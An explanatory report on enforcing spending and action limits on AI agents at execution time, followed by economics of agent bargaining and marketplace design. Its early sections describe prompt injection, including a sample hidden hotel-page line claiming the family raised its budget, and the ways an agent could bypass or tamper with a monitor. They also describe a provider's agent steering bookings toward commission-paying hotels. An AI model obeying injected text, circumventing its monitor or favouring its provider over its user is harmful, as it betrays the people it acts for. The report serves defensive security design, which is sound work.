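# Enforceable constraints on AI agents' transactions and actions at execution time

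## What it means to enforce a constraint on an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can search the web, send email, edit files, book travel and make payments. A constraint on an agent is a condition its actions must meet, such as a spending limit. Enforcing the constraint means setting up the software around the model, and the institutions around that software, so that a forbidden action does not take effect, whatever the model outputs. Much of the technique comes from the computer security of the 1970s, when engineers had to run untrusted programs on machines that also held other people's secrets.

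### The loop and the parties around it

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program is needed to turn that text into actions. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request that makes software outside the model do something, such as send an email or reserve a room. The program runs the tool and adds the output, called the tool result, to what the model reads next. The model then reasons again and makes another call, repeating this until it reports that the task is finished. Even reading a web page requires a tool call. In the browser agent described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the model makes a call to open the page and receives the page's content as the result.

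The loop makes an agent easier to control because the model can't deal with a bank or hotel directly, and another program has to carry out each request. But it also exposes the model to whatever strangers have written in the web pages and emails the agent opens, which reaches the model as text, just as the user's instructions do.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, and the counterparty is the other side of the deal, such as a hotel, an airline, or an agent working for one of them. Older security writing uses "principal" differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the entity inside a computer system that holds permissions and is accountable for their use.

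How closely the provider's interests match the principal's depends on the arrangement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) distinguishes a person who delegates to their own assistant from a client who hires an agent that another company runs as a service. The client may be unable to inspect how the hired agent makes its choices.

### One booking, from request to charge

Suppose a family asks its assistant to arrange a three-night trip for at most 2,000 euros, fees included (a simplified version of an example from Ciliberto and colleagues). The assistant has already committed 1,400 euros to trains and the first two nights, and still needs a room for the third.

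The family's request, including the cap, reaches the model as text, and the model calls a search tool. This is the earliest chance to intervene, because the program that runs the loop can refuse the search or screen the results. Anthropic screens results with trained detectors that scan for hidden instructions. When a detector finds a likely attack, the software warns the model to treat the content with suspicion.

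The results include a room at 590 euros. The model adds this to 1,400, gets 1,990, and writes a booking call. The call is only text until a program acts on it. Engineers use "execution time" for the moment between the request and its taking effect. Any place where software can allow or block the request is an enforcement point, including the program that runs the loop. If that program has a record of this hotel's 25-euro cleaning fee, it can calculate that the total would reach 2,015 euros and block the call.

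If the call goes through, the booking site can still reject it, and the payment service can reject the charge when the site requests payment. These enforcement points have access to different information. A card issuer, for example, sees the amount and the merchant but can't see what the family spent on trains with another card. Once the charge has gone through, the family can only cancel, ask for a refund or complain.

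Ciliberto and colleagues subtract commitments, including fees, from the budget instead of waiting for completed charges. Hotels often collect on departure, so if the budget shrank only when money moved, an agent could reserve several trips' worth of rooms without appearing to overspend.

### Instruction, check and remedy

The family's spending cap could be a sentence in the agent's prompt, a condition that a program checks before each booking, or grounds for a complaint after the money is spent.

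A constraint written into the prompt is an instruction, and a good model will usually follow it. But the instruction is only one input to the model's decision, and other text the model has read can outweigh it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls defences of this kind a best-effort heuristic. A developer can add "never reveal confidential information" to the prompt in a minute, but nothing guarantees that the agent will comply. Training a model to respect its users' intentions makes compliance more likely, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee either.

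A check before the action examines the request instead of the model. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for agents that write software, intercepts the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system and evaluates each one before the system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. Monitoring systems that react to events cannot offer that. The check also has to come after the model has filled in the details of a call, because until then there is no amount or recipient to judge. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore acts between that point and the running of the tool. When a user confirms a call, the monitor ties the confirmation to a digital fingerprint of the whole request, and changing any detail, such as raising the price of a family's approved room from 590 to 900 euros, voids it.

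A person could also do the checking. Ciliberto and colleagues observe, however, that requiring approval for every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Anthropic's browser agent has moved away from this approach. A classifier (a model trained to sort things into categories) now compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Users can still switch back to approving actions by hand.

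Remedies such as refunds, penalties and lawsuits come last. Most human commerce relies on them, and they work partly because people try to avoid breaches they expect to be held liable for. Ciliberto and colleagues doubt that this incentive carries over to AI agents. The law does not generally treat an agent as a legal person that can be held liable for a breach, and even if it did, liability alone would not give the agent a reason to avoid one. The people and companies behind the agent may remain liable, so the incentive still affects it indirectly, through whoever builds and deploys it.

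Some harms also can't be remedied afterwards. A hotel can return 15 euros, but no payment can retrieve a scan of the family's passport that the agent has emailed to a stranger. It seems reasonable to conclude that prior checks are worthwhile mainly where the harm is irreversible or the counterparty is hard to pursue, and that a refund would be enough for a small overrun at a reputable hotel. Palumbo and colleagues note that the crudest checks, such as forbidding all external email, block legitimate work along with the attacks.

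### Error, manipulation and conflicting interests

An agent may request a forbidden action by mistake. It might overlook the cleaning fee, or try to book a room a second time because the site stopped responding and it could not tell whether the first attempt had succeeded. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, cautiously counts an allowed attempt against the quota even if its outcome is unknown.

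Reminders and simple sanity checks might be enough if mistakes were the only worry, but agents also face determined attackers, mainly because of prompt injection. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished features that prevent accidents from features that stop a determined person, and thought it wrong to say that a system with only the first kind provides any security.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material that an agent reads, that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an attacker might hide a line in a hotel's web page saying that the family has raised its limit to 5,000 euros. The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers fixed that problem by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database does not run the contents as a command. In *Prompt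 injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the same fix is not available for prompt injection because a language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including the developer's rules, the user's request and the hotel's page.

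David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its authority on their behalf. The post advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do, than on keeping hostile text out. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

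Models have become much harder to fool. In Anthropic's current test, which uses attacks from professional testers, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without added safeguards, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5. With the detectors and the action classifier on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

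These are large improvements, and current agents are not easy targets. But part of the drop from 3.8% to zero comes from software that inspects actions before they run, which is a reason to use such software. More capable models are also not necessarily more resistant to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka et al., 2026) reports that capability and robustness were only weakly correlated in a large public attack competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

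Even if a provider trains the model carefully and wants the family's cap respected, a stranger's web page may alter the agent's behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and place the enforcement entirely outside it.

The interests of an agent's provider and its user can also conflict. A travel agency's agent may, as the agency intends, favor a hotel that pays the agency a commission. An outside check doesn't need to identify why the agent made a bad booking. If a booking would bring the total to 2,015 euros and exceed the cap, the program can refuse it based on the total alone, whether the agent left out a fee, was misled by a hostile page or favored a hotel that pays a commission.

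### The reference monitor

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force faced a similar problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but authorised users could write programs to reach data that was not theirs. A hijacked agent poses much the same danger because it uses real credentials for someone else. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between programs and everything they might use and checks each attempt at access against a list of what the user is authorised to do. The report set three requirements for this mechanism.

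The system must invoke the monitor every time. Anderson reasoned that programs that can skip it become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this property its usual name, complete mediation. For the family's assistant, a check on the booking tool gives little protection if the agent can also open a browser and type the card number into the hotel's payment form.

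In discussing complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. *AgentBouncer* stores decisions and reuses them when the same request recurs during a run. That may be sensible for permission to read a file, but it would fail for a budget, where a 590-euro booking that was acceptable in the morning may exceed the remaining funds by the afternoon.

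The monitor must be tamper-proof. If the assistant can edit the file that sets the cap at 2,000, the cap is no longer enforced. *Agenra* therefore lets the agent request actions but not issue approvals or change the policy, which is the constraints written in a form that a program can apply.

Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that restriction while most of the operating system was running on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor at those times, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to examine. Size matters because ordinary use does not expose the flaws, since, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, people doing their normal work do not try improper routes. Hiring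 attackers can help, but if they fail to break in, Anderson wrote, the security of the system is still unknown. The same is true when no prompt injection succeeds in a test.

Current designs meet this last requirement to very different degrees. *Agenra* checks calls with a compact core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. *AgentBouncer* intercepts every relevant request but leaves the cases that its preset profile does not cover to a language model, and Anthropic's classifier is also a trained model. Trained models can judge whether an action suits the task, which fixed rules handle badly. But nobody can examine these models exhaustively, as Anderson intended, so their reliability is known only from measured error rates.

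Even a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements would enforce only the policy it had, using the facts it received. *Agenra* describes a monitor that follows its lookup rule correctly but approves the wrong recipient because the address directory is compromised. A missing rule is just as damaging. If the family's policy mentions only the 2,000 euros, the travel agency's agent can book them into the commission-paying hotel for 580 euros when a better one down the street costs 500, and the monitor will allow the booking.

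## Deciding whether agents should bargain and buy on their own

A family that can cap its assistant's spending at 2,000 euros still has to decide whether to let it buy anything at all. The economic case for letting it buy rests on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing the agreement. If software does that work for almost nothing, people can make many useful deals that they now skip. Some advocates extend this argument to disputes over noise, fumes and building plans, which governments now mostly settle with rules. The reasoning goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase.

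### Coase on cattle, crops and the cost of a deal

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, wrote about businesses that harm their neighbours, such as a factory whose smoke drifts over nearby houses. Most economists of the time wanted to make the factory pay damages, tax it or move it. Coase objected that stopping the smoke spares the neighbours but hurts the factory, so someone has to decide which of the two should bear a loss.

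His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's unfenced land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6 tons, so at a dollar a ton, the third steer does 3 dollars' worth of damage. Suppose it would earn the cattle-raiser 2.50 dollars. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping the third steer would lose 50 cents, so the cattle-raiser does without it. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to 3 dollars to have the herd reduced by one, and the cattle-raiser gains by accepting anything above 2.50. The cattle-raiser therefore gives up the third steer under either rule, but would keep it under both if it earned 4 dollars. The law determines who pays whom, but the herd ends up at the size that gives meat and crops the highest combined value.

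This result became known as the Coase theorem, and it holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. Traders have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Removing the third steer is worth 50 cents to the two neighbours combined. If the deal costs a dollar to arrange, nobody arranges it, and the steer stays if the law lets cattle roam. So with realistic bargaining costs, the legal rule changes what the land produces.

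Coase described alternatives to bargaining. One firm could own both the farm and the herd, the government could regulate, or everyone could put up with the harm. He thought economists overrated regulation, partly because general rules also apply in cases they plainly don't suit. But he accepted that regulation might well work better than bargaining when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people.

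### A clean-air fee and a price for the neighbourhood

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, thinks AI agents could make bargaining easy even among large numbers of people. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Krier imagines everyone having a highly capable personal agent. Each agent represents its owner's preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturday but not Sunday, and can deal with millions of other agents at once.

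Krier's first example is a delivery truck. A family with an asthmatic child wants diesel fumes off its street, so its agent posts a high price for entry. The truck's agent adds up the residents' prices and compares the total with the cost of another route. If the detour costs 4 euros and the residents want 3, the truck pays the fee and drives through. If they want 6, it takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. A ban on trucks could not distinguish these trips, the fault Coase found in general rules. Krier concedes that some such contracts might cost more to enforce than they are worth, and suggests automated escrow and reputation systems to reduce that cost.

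The other example is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area. Today the two sides fight over the planning authority. Krier would have the developer's agent find the price at which every homeowner would agree. If the developer will pay it, the building goes up and the homeowners receive compensation. If not, the homeowners evidently value the neighbourhood more than the developer values the site. The homeowners can form a bargaining club to stop any one owner from holding out for an absurd sum. Each privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

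So that money doesn't decide everything, Krier would let agents vote on their owners' behalf on questions of shared values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. Each person would have equal weight, whatever their wealth.

### Demand, supply and the design of markets

*The Coasean Singularity?* by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), a chapter by five economists, covers ordinary shopping and hiring. It starts from the observation that people rarely want an agent for its own sake. Few people enjoy compiling a price list for gas grills, so demand for the agent derives from demand for a better grill or a free afternoon. Some errands are enjoyable in themselves, and in slides for a talk on the chapter, Horton and colleagues cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about the pleasure of going out to buy envelopes. People will delegate if the agent decides better than they would, or if it saves them a lot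 of effort and decides about as well or even slightly worse.

How much people can delegate to an agent depends on how hard their wishes are to state. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer may care about many things, such as schools, commuting time, layout and light, and small errors in describing these preferences add up. Booking the family's third night falls between the two. The family can state a price and a number of beds, but may not think to mention that it needs a quiet street. A good agent must also recognise when to stop and ask.

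On the supply side, the chapter distinguishes agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A booking site's own agent has better access to the site's data and needs no setup, but it may steer the family towards rooms that earn the site more, and it won't look at other sites. An agent the family brings can compare sites and is more likely to act in the family's interest, but the sites may slow it down or block it. Because copying software costs almost nothing, agents could become free and be funded by advertising, as search engines are, which would give the provider a reason to please someone other than the user.

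The most ambitious part of the chapter concerns market rules that economists have long admired but people find too laborious. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, published by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley in 1962, each side of a market ranks the other. In a job market, for example, applicants apply to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. In the final matching, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to what they got. But the method needs full rankings, and nobody will rank thousands of jobs by hand. An agent could derive a ranking from a paragraph about what its owner wants. If a rule required all agents to ask every permitted question, an agent could also ask an employer about maternity leave without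 revealing anything about its owner.

It is less clear that consumers would end up paying less. Agents should be harder to sway with exaggerated advertising claims and should keep people from signing up for phone contracts that don't fit their use. But sellers may respond with prices that are harder to compare, or use what an agent reveals about its owner to charge that owner more. Price differences between shops persisted after the arrival of the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

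The change may also come slowly. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) points out that agents could write a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, but asks who would sign it and whether people should be liable for terms they cannot read. Inside a firm, a purchasing agent depends on what employees tell it, and employees have reason to play down the benefits of a new component that would make their jobs harder. Bryan compares agents to the motor vehicle. A farmer in 1885 could easily have foreseen driving to market, but the larger gains came from the tractor, which needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics.

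### Effort as a signal, and the flood of messages

Some transaction costs convey useful information. A reader of Krier's essay objected on the Cosmos Institute's site that taking trouble over something shows that a person wants it or is good at it. A tailored cover letter used to show an employer that the applicant had thought about the job, but it is much weaker evidence when an agent can write 300 overnight. Waiting can also convey information. In the bargaining model of Peter Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, people who stand to gain more are more impatient and settle sooner, and information comes out faster when they lose more by waiting. Agents that can haggle for months at almost no cost may therefore reveal less about what their principals want, unless the principals are in a hurry.

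Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately make posting harder again, by charging for each post or verifying that a person wrote it. The reader who raised the objection also mentioned AI interviewers, from which an employer may learn more than it did from the letter. These replies are reasonable, but a fee is an imperfect substitute for effort, because a letter takes rich and poor applicants about the same time to write, while a 20-euro application fee mainly deters poor ones.

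Messages that are cheap to send also impose costs on whoever has to read them. Suppose a hotel spends 5 cents on computing to answer a request for a quote, while the family pays nothing to ask. Its assistant will then go from 100 hotels to 500 for an expected saving of 2 euros, although the 400 extra answers cost the hotels 20 euros. If each hotel charged 5 cents a request, the assistant would stop when the expected saving from another quote fell below about 5 cents, which is what the quote costs to produce. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already offers "pay-per-crawl", which lets site owners charge agents for visits. Such charges seem a sound remedy for congestion, but a dominant platform could also use them to keep rival agents away from its customers.

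A charge doesn't help when agents misread each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. They never reach a deal, even if both sides would gain from one. In another example, a dozen agents ask to license the same work at once, the owner's agent interprets this as high demand and raises the price, and all twelve may then refuse. People would probably notice the problem and talk to each other. Agents need either the judgement to do something similar or a marketplace with common rules for making offers.

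### Wealth, starting rights and harms without a price

Krier expects good agents to become as common as good phones, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Another reader at the Cosmos Institute's site feared that richer people would instead have cleverer agents and use them to cheat the payment system. Shahidi and colleagues observe that if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price may rise with the stakes, although they expect the benefit of extra computing to tail off. Krier's remedy is public support, through either "agent vouchers" modelled on Sweden's school vouchers or a basic allowance of computing for everyone.

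A voucher gives a poor household a good negotiator but no extra money to negotiate with. Suppose a household with an asthmatic child would want 20 euros to accept a diesel truck on its street, but could spare only 5 euros to keep one away. Using the street as a shortcut is worth 10 euros to the truck's owner. If the household starts with a right to clean air, the truck stays out because the owner won't pay 20 euros. If the owner starts with a right to drive there, the truck comes through because the household can't offer the 10 euros needed to stop it. Bargaining is free in both cases, but the outcome depends on who holds the right, unlike in the cattle example.

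Krier accepts this point and adds that people generally demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one. He prefers to begin with the rights courts have built up over centuries and to leave any changes to democratic politics, which he thinks agents could also improve. That is a fair answer, but the political fight over trucks would continue as a fight over whether residents or drivers start with the right.

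Krier wants no bargaining over some harms. Someone who intends to release a pathogen is not looking for a deal, and no payment could compensate for a pandemic. He leaves such cases to the state, which would forbid the act outright. The state would also run the courts that make a haulage firm pay the clean-air fee it agreed to. In his scheme, the law is the outermost of several layers that limit what an agent may do. The family also needs flat prohibitions, such as one against sending its passports to strangers.

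### What each side knows and won't say

Another difficulty remains even when negotiating is free, everyone has enough money and the rights are clear. Only the buyer knows the most it would pay, only the seller knows the least it would accept, and each gains by misstating its limit.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller with one object and one buyer. Each knows their own value for the object but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a deal makes sense. Either may refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidizes the trade. They proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof covers every set of rules, including those in which both sides confide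 in a neutral broker, so it still applies when agents bargain faster or exchange more messages.

Their worked example shows how deals are lost. The hotel's lowest acceptable price and the family's highest are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 euros. Both name a price at the same moment, and if the family's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The hotel therefore has a reason to ask for more than its minimum, and the family to offer less than its maximum. In the equilibrium, where neither can do better given how the other behaves, the hotel asks for two thirds of its true minimum plus 25, and the family offers two thirds of its true maximum plus 8.33. If the hotel's minimum is 50 and the family's maximum is 70, the hotel asks for 58.33, the family offers 55, and they miss a deal worth 20 euros to them jointly. With a maximum of 80, the family would have offered 61.67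 and got the room for 60.

In general they trade only if the family's value exceeds the hotel's by at least 25 euros, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure yields larger total gains on average in this example. Their figures imply that only 56% of the worthwhile deals go through, but that these carry 84% of the available gain, because the lost deals are mostly small. An outsider could make the remaining deals happen with a subsidy, but it would have to average 16.67 euros per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade when every worthwhile deal goes through. The subsidy has to be this large because giving both sides a reason to be honest requires that each receive, on average, the whole gain from the deal, so together they must receive twice what the deal produces.

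There are several ways around the theorem. It assumes that a euro is worth the same to people however rich they are and that they don't mind risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if risk aversion or the effect of wealth on their choices is large enough. They also cite earlier findings that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so inefficiency is less of a concern for a family choosing among hundreds of hotels than for a developer who needs one particular plot. Another way is to commit early. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an older procedure that makes trade efficient without a subsidy, but some people who already know their own value expect to lose by joining. Agents could perhaps bind their principals to such rules before any particular deal comes up, though the family would then sometimes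 have to go through with a purchase it would rather refuse. Researchers have also begun to test how much AI agents should tell each other, as in *Who Should Know What?* (2026).

### The bargaining club with three owners

Krier's developer has a harder problem than the hotel because every owner has to agree. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied such decisions where each person's gain or loss is known only to that person and is independent of the others'. They proved under very mild conditions that the probability of everyone agreeing to a worthwhile project falls to zero as the number of people grows.

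Kominers and Weyl explain in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* that this applies to any procedure that lets each owner opt out and brings in no outside money. They imagine a buyer who makes offers generous enough that each owner accepts with 95% probability. With 100 owners, the chance that all accept is 0.95^100, or less than 1%. With ten owners, it would be about 60%. In a large enough group, someone will probably refuse because they are truly attached to their house, not because they are bluffing.

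The bargaining club can fail to make a worthwhile sale with just three owners. Suppose their true minimums are 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 euros, and the site is worth 75,000 to the developer. The minimums add up to 60,000, so a sale would create a gain of 15,000. But Krier would have every owner receive the same price. The third owner will refuse less than 30,000, so the club must ask for at least 90,000, and the developer walks away.

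The club could instead pay each owner what they asked for. If all three are honest, the total is 60,000 and the sale goes through. But the first owner, guessing what the site is worth to the developer, can ask for 25,000 instead of 10,000. The total rises to 75,000, which the developer can just afford, and the first owner takes the entire gain. If the second owner then asks for even 1,000 more, the sale fails.

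Krier argues that a common price removes this temptation, since overstating your minimum doesn't raise your own payment. That is true for the first two owners but not for the third, whose minimum sets the price. If the site had been worth 120,000 to the developer, the third owner could have claimed a minimum of 40,000 and received it.

*A Second-Best Mechanism for Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2010) closes that gap by setting the price from the buyers' bids. Several developers bid for the whole site, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the owners divide the money in shares fixed beforehand. The sale goes ahead only if every owner's share covers that owner's stated minimum. A stated minimum can therefore block a sale but never change the payment, so each owner does best to state it honestly. With equal shares, the second-highest bid must again reach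 90,000, three times the highest minimum, 30,000. Shares of a sixth, a third and a half would lower this to 60,000, but someone would already have to know the minimums to choose those shares. Grossman and colleagues prove that no procedure does better on average if it must make honesty each person's best choice, pay for itself, leave no owner worse off and work without knowledge of other people's values.

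To deter extreme demands, Krier proposes an "option fee", a regular charge set as a percentage of the price an owner claims. At 2% a year, claiming 25,000 instead of 10,000 would cost the first owner an extra 300 euros annually. He would also require owners who veto a project to compensate the wider public, such as people who would have rented there. Both measures would probably get more buildings built, but if owners must pay to refuse, the club is no longer voluntary in the sense that made it attractive. Kominers and Weyl accept this and argue that combining many owners' property requires some coercion unless sellers compete. *Concordance Among Holdouts* (2011) proposes that the owners accept or reject an offer as a group, and that each receive at least the best estimate, based on other people's information, of what the property is worth to them.

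Some bargains also fail because nobody can check whether the other side has kept its word. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so shrink the pool of customers they all sell to. Every firm would gain if all held back, but each does better by automating more, and none can observe how much its rivals have automated. Free negotiation doesn't help, because each firm would still have the same reason to break an agreement. A milder version of the problem arises when one side has to pay first and trust the other to deliver. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by letting agents write their own contracts.

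### One purchase, with and without a limit on losses

Few of these obstacles stand between the family and a hotel room. Many hotels compete, only one has to say yes, and a good deal that falls through costs little. For a purchase like this the decision is mostly a matter of comparing the effort saved with what might go wrong:

*expected gain = time saved − fee − (chance of a bad purchase × loss if it happens)*

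Suppose the assistant saves the family 15 euros' worth of time per booking, charges 1 euro and makes a bad purchase once in a hundred bookings. These figures are illustrative. If refunds and spending limits keep the loss from a bad purchase to 400 euros, the expected gain per booking is 15 − 1 − 4, or 10 euros. If the loss can reach 5,000 euros, because the assistant holds a card with a high limit and a dishonest seller keeps the money, the same error rate produces an expected loss of 36 euros per booking (15 − 1 − 50). At that error rate, the family breaks even when a bad purchase loses 1,400 euros. With 5,000 euros at risk, the assistant is worth using only if it makes a bad purchase less than about once in 357 bookings.

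The family could also let the assistant search and haggle but approve each booking themselves. If that cuts the time saved to 11 euros and the chance of a bad purchase to one in a thousand, the expected gain with 5,000 euros at risk is 11 − 1 − 5, or 5 euros. Approval by hand is then better than an uncapped agent but worse than a capped one. A cap is therefore worth up to 5 euros a booking to this family. It is not worth having if it costs them more than that, for instance by repeatedly blocking rooms they would have liked.

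Averages suit small, frequent purchases, but a family that could not absorb a loss of 5,000 euros should give that loss more weight than the formula does. The formula also leaves out ordinary bad advice. If one booking in eight goes to the commission-paying hotel instead of a better room that costs 80 euros less, the family loses an average of 10 euros per booking. This cancels the gain from the capped agent, even though every booking stays within the budget.

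## Designing a marketplace for agents

Whoever runs a marketplace for AI agents decides which agents may enter, how they find each other and set prices, and who can halt trading when something goes wrong. The operator can also detect patterns that no single buyer's software can. The monitor on a family's assistant may flag a room as too expensive, but it can't detect that ten thousand other assistants are about to cancel rooms in the same town. Most designs for such markets have not been implemented, but stock exchanges have run automated trading under comparable rules for more than a decade.

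### Closed platforms and an open web

Shopping agents have mostly had to use websites built for people. Some companies offer their own agents, such as Amazon's Rufus, which helps customers find and compare Amazon's products. General-purpose assistants can use many sites, but often by pointing and clicking as a person would. An assistant booking a hotel this way has no hotel agent to talk to, so it can ask only what the booking form allows. A form with boxes for dates and guests has no place to ask whether the street is quiet, or whether the hotel would drop the cleaning fee if the guests stay a second night.

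If hotels also had agents, assistants could communicate with them directly. In a closed market, the company that supplies the assistants would let them deal only with sellers it has admitted, as an app store carries only approved apps. In an open market, any assistant could contact any seller's agent, as any browser can load any website. Meta took a step towards a closed market in March 2025, when it gave businesses free agents that customers could reach only on Meta's own platforms.

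The operator of a closed market can expel fraudulent sellers, collect ratings and insure buyers against their agents' mistakes. It is also in a good position to enforce constraints, because every offer and payment passes through its systems. On the open web, no single operator handles every transaction, so the family's own software or its bank has to check the constraints, and sellers need some portable proof of who they are.

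But the operator of a closed market can charge sellers heavily for access and sell them the top places in the rankings. The family might also have a personal assistant in one closed market and a work assistant in another, with no way for the two to coordinate a trip. In an open web, the family's assistant could bypass the booking site, which would then have to earn its commission with services such as trip insurance or help with disputes. Agents would still need a way to find sellers, though, and a company that ran the dominant directory could sell the top places there too. A common technical standard is therefore not enough to keep a market open.

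### A separate economy with its own money

A market open to every agent can still be partly separated from the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another, and classifies these economies in two ways. A sandbox economy can be intentional, meaning someone built it for a purpose, or emergent, meaning it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. Its boundary with the human economy can be permeable or impermeable, depending on how much events on one side affect the other.

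A laboratory market with play money and a trial in which licensed agents buy real goods are both intentional, but only the trial is permeable. An emergent market could be partly impermeable by accident, if people and AI systems found it awkward to pay each other. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading toward an emergent and permeable market, in which agents join the existing economy. They add that no single actor can change this direction. A platform that isolated its agents to contain a crash would probably lose users to platforms that didn't.

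One possible safeguard is to have agents trade in a separate currency of credits. Regulators would control how credits convert into ordinary money, so that a collapse in the credit market would not immediately drain bank accounts. The paper illustrates this with two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistant whose user cares less gives way in exchange for the other's credits, which it can later spend on something its user wants more. This is an attractive way to settle conflicts, but an assistant could exploit it by requesting rooms its user doesn't want and collecting credits for giving way.

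Credits could also make bargaining fairer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of giving everyone the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or access to data. The result is fair if nobody would swap their purchases and leftover currency for anyone else's. Suppose two families have 100 credits each. The first values a beach room at 80 credits and a room by the station at 30, while the second values them at 50 and 40. At prices of 45 and 25, the first takes the beach room and the second takes the station room. The second family also prefers the beach room, but not by enough to pay 20 credits more for it, so neither family would swap.

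Tomašev and colleagues concede that, even with equal credits, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly. People without agents would have no say at all. If a rich family can buy as many credits as it likes, the equal start means little, but if nobody can convert credits into euros, a hotel has little reason to accept them. The scheme therefore seems better suited to dividing a shared pool, such as a city's public computing budget, than to selling hotel rooms. The paper proposes the scheme but does not report a working market built this way.

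### One room through an auction

Other proposals deal with how buyers and sellers find each other and agree on a price. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses online advertising as its model. When someone opens a web page, an exchange offers the advertising space to competing programs, collects their bids and picks a winner within a tenth of a second.

Suppose the family has 600 euros left for its third night and asks such an exchange to book a room. A program first turns the request into a specification with four parts. The objective is to book a room, the domain is hotels in this town on this date, the constraints are a limit of 600 euros including fees and an answer by tonight, and the quality requirements are things software can measure, such as the number of beds. The exchange sends this specification to "hubs", which coordinate teams of agents and bid for whole jobs.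 Each hub replies with a price, an expected quality, a completion time and a risk of failure. The exchange combines these into a score according to the family's preferences, and the hub with the best score wins the job and assigns its own agents to search and book. If too few hubs qualify to compete, the exchange skips the auction and assigns the job at a standard price based on past data.

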